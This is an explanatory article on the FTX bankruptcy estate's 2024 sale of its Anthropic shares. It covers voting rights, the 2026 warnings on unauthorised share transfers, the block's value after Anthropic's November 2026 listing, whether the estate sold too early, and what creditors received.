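Dario Amodei explained some of his reasoning about Gulf money in a memo to staff the following year, though not about this sale. He had previously warned that such investment could give "soft power" to authoritarian governments, according to CNBC (2025). In the memo, which Wired obtained and described in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, he argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the forefront of AI without the region's capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give investors no leverage over the company. Mubadala's purchase of non-voting shares from a bankrupt seller roughly fits that description, but Anthropic had not said whether it would now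 accept Saudi money.

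## What did the sale change for Anthropic's ownership and for FTX's creditors?

The two sales replaced one bankrupt shareholder with more than 40 new ones. Anthropic issued no shares and received no money, so every other shareholder's percentage stayed the same. Mubadala's company ATIC bought about 37% of Clifton Bay's shares, or 2.9% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis as of January 2024.

Anthropic did raise money when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, because it sold new shares. It expected the offering and a private sale alongside it to bring in about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

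### Votes and board seats

Clifton Bay's shares carried no votes. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that holders of its Series B stock had no voting rights, which matches CNBC's report on the March sale. There is no sign that Clifton Bay ever had a seat on Anthropic's board or that any buyer gained one with the shares.

The shares still had no votes when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of 17 November, describes two main classes of stock, Class A with one vote per share and Class N with no votes except where the law requires them. The two classes otherwise differ only in conversion rights. The former Clifton Bay shares correspond to Class N. Anthropic describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners", which doesn't fit Jane Street or the Ford Foundation, so the buyers from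 FTX are presumably a minority within the class.

Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated party. Someone who buys former FTX shares on the stock market can therefore get votes that Clifton Bay never had, but those votes have little influence. If all Class N shares became Class A, the whole block that Clifton Bay once owned would have about 1.7% of the votes on most matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

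### The 2026 warning about share transfers

Clifton Bay sold its shares with Anthropic's cooperation. Many later sellers apparently did not have it, and in 2026 the company warned that their buyers might own nothing. The warning, first published on 11 February, states that any transfer of Anthropic's stock, or of "any interest" in it, is void without the board's approval (Anthropic, 2026). The Defiant's *Anthropic Flags Unauthorized Tokenized Shares* reported an update on 12 May with a direct warning against unauthorised sales.

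The May version of the page named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*. Hiive had organised two of the funds that bought shares from FTX in March 2024, and a Forge fund had bought in both FTX sales. Both platforms told Axios they handled only transfers that the company concerned had approved. Anthropic soon cut the list to four and removed Hiive, whose chief executive complained that nobody had contacted him beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally*. A later version names only Unicorns Exchange.

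The warning also says that special-purpose funds are not allowed to acquire Anthropic stock. About 13 of the 24 buyers on the March 2024 list appear to have been such funds, but the warning probably doesn't threaten their purchases, because those needed Anthropic's signature and a federal court's approval. Delaware law also limits restrictions that a company imposes after someone has acquired shares, and Axios notes that the holder has to agree to them.

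People who invested in those funds are in a weaker position, especially if they bought their interest from another investor. They are not Anthropic shareholders, and a resold fund interest might count as an unapproved "interest in Anthropic stock". Axios expected little enforcement because a legal fight over small investors could have delayed the listing.

### From 44.5 million shares to 445 million

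Before the listing, Anthropic split each share into ten. The 44,539,240 shares that Clifton Bay had sold became 445,392,400, and the 2024 price of $30.0045 per share is equivalent to about $3.00 after the split. The split did not change the holding's value.

Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, and the block would be 3.4% of them. The final percentage was probably a little lower because Anthropic sold more shares than the 825 million it had proposed in the draft prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. If the estimate included none of the additional 302 million shares, the block was about 3.3% of the company.

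The FTX buyers could have sold only a small part of their shares in the offering. Under the draft prospectus, existing shareholders were to sell about 23.6 million shares, equal to 5% of the block, and those sellers may not have included any FTX buyers. Some buyers may have resold privately, with Anthropic's approval, between 2024 and the listing.

Clifton Bay's shares are easy to confuse with 4,453,900 other Series B shares that Anthropic bought from the US government and resold in October 2025. The previous owners, whom the prospectus does not name, had forfeited those shares to the government. The forfeited shares cannot have come from Clifton Bay's block, because the estate had already sold that block to other buyers.

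The number is almost exactly a tenth of Clifton Bay's 44,539,240, but there is an innocent explanation. At the Series B price of $11.2261, Clifton Bay's shares cost $500 million and the forfeited shares cost $50 million. Two investors who put in round sums would have ended up with numbers like these. (If the prospectus had already adjusted the smaller number for the split, that investment was $5 million.)

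### What the shares were worth after the listing

The shares that the estate sold for $1.34 billion were worth roughly $40 billion in late November 2026.

| Date and price in November 2026 | Price per share | Value of the block | Multiple of the 2024 proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $83.00 | $37.0 billion | 28 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $49.7 billion | 37 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion | 32 |
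| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $39.6 billion | 30 |
| 27 November, average of one executive's sales | $90.60 | $40.4 billion | 30 |

The two prices for 19 November come from Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written article based on a report by the cryptocurrency site Decrypt. This is a weak source, but the closing price is plausible given that, according to Zinner, the shares fell back to near $83 on 20 November before closing at $88.91. The 27 November price is better supported, because Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported selling 830,000 shares that day in two batches, at $90.00 and $91.87, in *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026).

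Nobody could have sold the whole block at these prices, because it was about 40% as large as the public offering and selling that many shares at once would have pushed the price down.

Some published figures are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the 7.84% that Clifton Bay owned in January 2024 by a valuation of $1.5 trillion that investors were discussing in October 2026. The article admits that this ignores later dilution, but its headline does not. Anthropic's share count had more than doubled since the sale, so the correct percentage was less than half as large:

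- With the 2024 percentage: $1.5 trillion × 7.84% = $117.6 billion.
- With the percentage expected after the listing: $1.5 trillion × 3.4% = $51 billion.

The offering price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.09 trillion, about 64 times the $17.0 billion implied by the 2024 price. But the price of each share had risen only 28-fold, because much of the increase in the company's value came from new investors' money or belonged to the shares they had received.

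The $35 billion windfall that Grigera Naón attributes to Jane Street is wrong for another reason. It is close to the value of the entire block at $78 a share, the top of the price range that Anthropic had proposed. Jane Street's purchase in March 2024 would have been worth about $2.6 billion at that price. (The article's text also gives the stake's likely value as "over $35 million", presumably a slip for billion.)

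### Should the estate have waited?

Bankman-Fried thinks the estate sold badly. In an interview with *The New York Times* in November 2026, he criticised the administrators who took over FTX, according to Grigera Naón. By late November, the shares were worth about $39 billion more than the estate had received for them.

The estate's lawyers saw the sale as routine. Dietderich told the court it was a way of "putting the money in the bank", The Block reported. The estate's job was to pay creditors, who had been unable to withdraw their money since November 2022. Keeping the shares would have meant betting their repayments on a single young company, and customers' money had already been put at risk once without their consent.

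No one with better information acted as if a 30-fold rise was coming, either. Anthropic knew more about its prospects than the administrators did, and it sold new shares at the same price. Its executives would have tried hard to sell fewer if they had foreseen what the shares would be worth in 2026.

Picking out the assets that went up is also easy. Basis Desk lists other FTX sales that look premature, including the sale of 25 to 30 million SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, at about $64 each in 2024. SOL reached $293.31 in January 2025, but the price ticker on the same page showed it at $68.50 on about 20 November 2026. If the estate had held its SOL until Anthropic's listing, it would have gained about 7% and kept its creditors waiting two more years.

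Creditors also had less to gain from waiting than the $39 billion suggests, because customers' claims were fixed in dollars. Customers could have received less if Anthropic had failed. If it had done very well, they would have received their full claims and some interest, but the rest could have gone to people with lower priority. Bankman-Fried and Clifton Bay's other owners would have been paid last, though the government would probably have tried to take their share. A settlement might have given customers more, but it was not guaranteed.

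The criticism is stronger for the second sale than for the first. By the end of May 2024 the estate had $6.4 billion in cash from before the sales and had agreed to sell shares to the March buyers for another $884 million, so it had less need of the $452 million from the last shares. Those shares would have been worth about $13.7 billion in late November 2026. The administrators could have kept them as a limited gamble, or offered creditors a choice between cash and an interest in the shares. But offering millions of customers that choice would have been hard because every transfer of the stock needed Anthropic's cooperation. Selling was reasonable given what the administrators knew, even for the second batch.

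Judge Lewis Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for his investments when sentencing him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, six days after Clifton Bay signed the first sale agreement. The defence had argued that customers stood to get their money back. Kaplan called that claim misleading and speculative, and said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not earn a shorter sentence by repaying his victims out of the winnings. He also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11 billion.

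This reasoning also applies at the 2026 share price. Bankman-Fried took the money without permission, and his customers bore the risk whether or not the investment succeeded. Grigera Naón writes that the collapse exposed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts. In November 2022, the Anthropic shares could have covered only a small part of it.

### What creditors received

When the bankruptcy court confirmed the debtors' repayment plan in October 2024, FTX estimated that it would have between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion to distribute. The Anthropic sales supplied about 8% to 9% of that total, which made the shares one of the estate's most valuable assets.

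About 98% of creditors had claims of $50,000 or less, and the plan entitled them to just under 120% of what FTX had owed them. Payments to this group began on 18 February 2025. Larger rounds followed that year, one of more than $5 billion starting on 30 May and one of about $1.6 billion starting on 30 September.

These percentages are generous only in dollars, because the plan valued claims at prices from November 2022, when the cryptocurrency market was very low. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for about $16,900 and would have received roughly $20,000 under the terms for small creditors. A bitcoin cost nearly $59,000 on the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Many customers would have been far better off getting their coins back, regardless of what the estate did with its Anthropic shares.

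### What became of Clifton Bay?

The plan took effect on 3 January 2025 and set up the FTX Recovery Trust to collect the remaining assets, pursue lawsuits and pay creditors. Some companies had already left the bankruptcy by then. The *Order Confirming Chapter 11 Plan* records that the cases of FTX Turkey and Zubr Exchange, among others, had been dismissed.

The plan pooled the assets and debts of most of the remaining companies, so the distinction between Clifton Bay, which had owned the Anthropic shares, and its main creditor, Alameda Research Ltd, had little effect on what customers received.

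The trust also took over lawsuits that the debtors had started. For example, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion* names the trust as plaintiff in a case against Neil Patel and others. The case number dates from 2024, before the trust existed, so one or more FTX companies must have brought the suit. Any of Clifton Bay's claims still open in January 2025 probably passed to the trust in the same way.

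Clifton Bay may still legally exist. A Delaware limited liability company exists until someone cancels its registration, even if it has no business left, and it is unclear whether the trust has done this.
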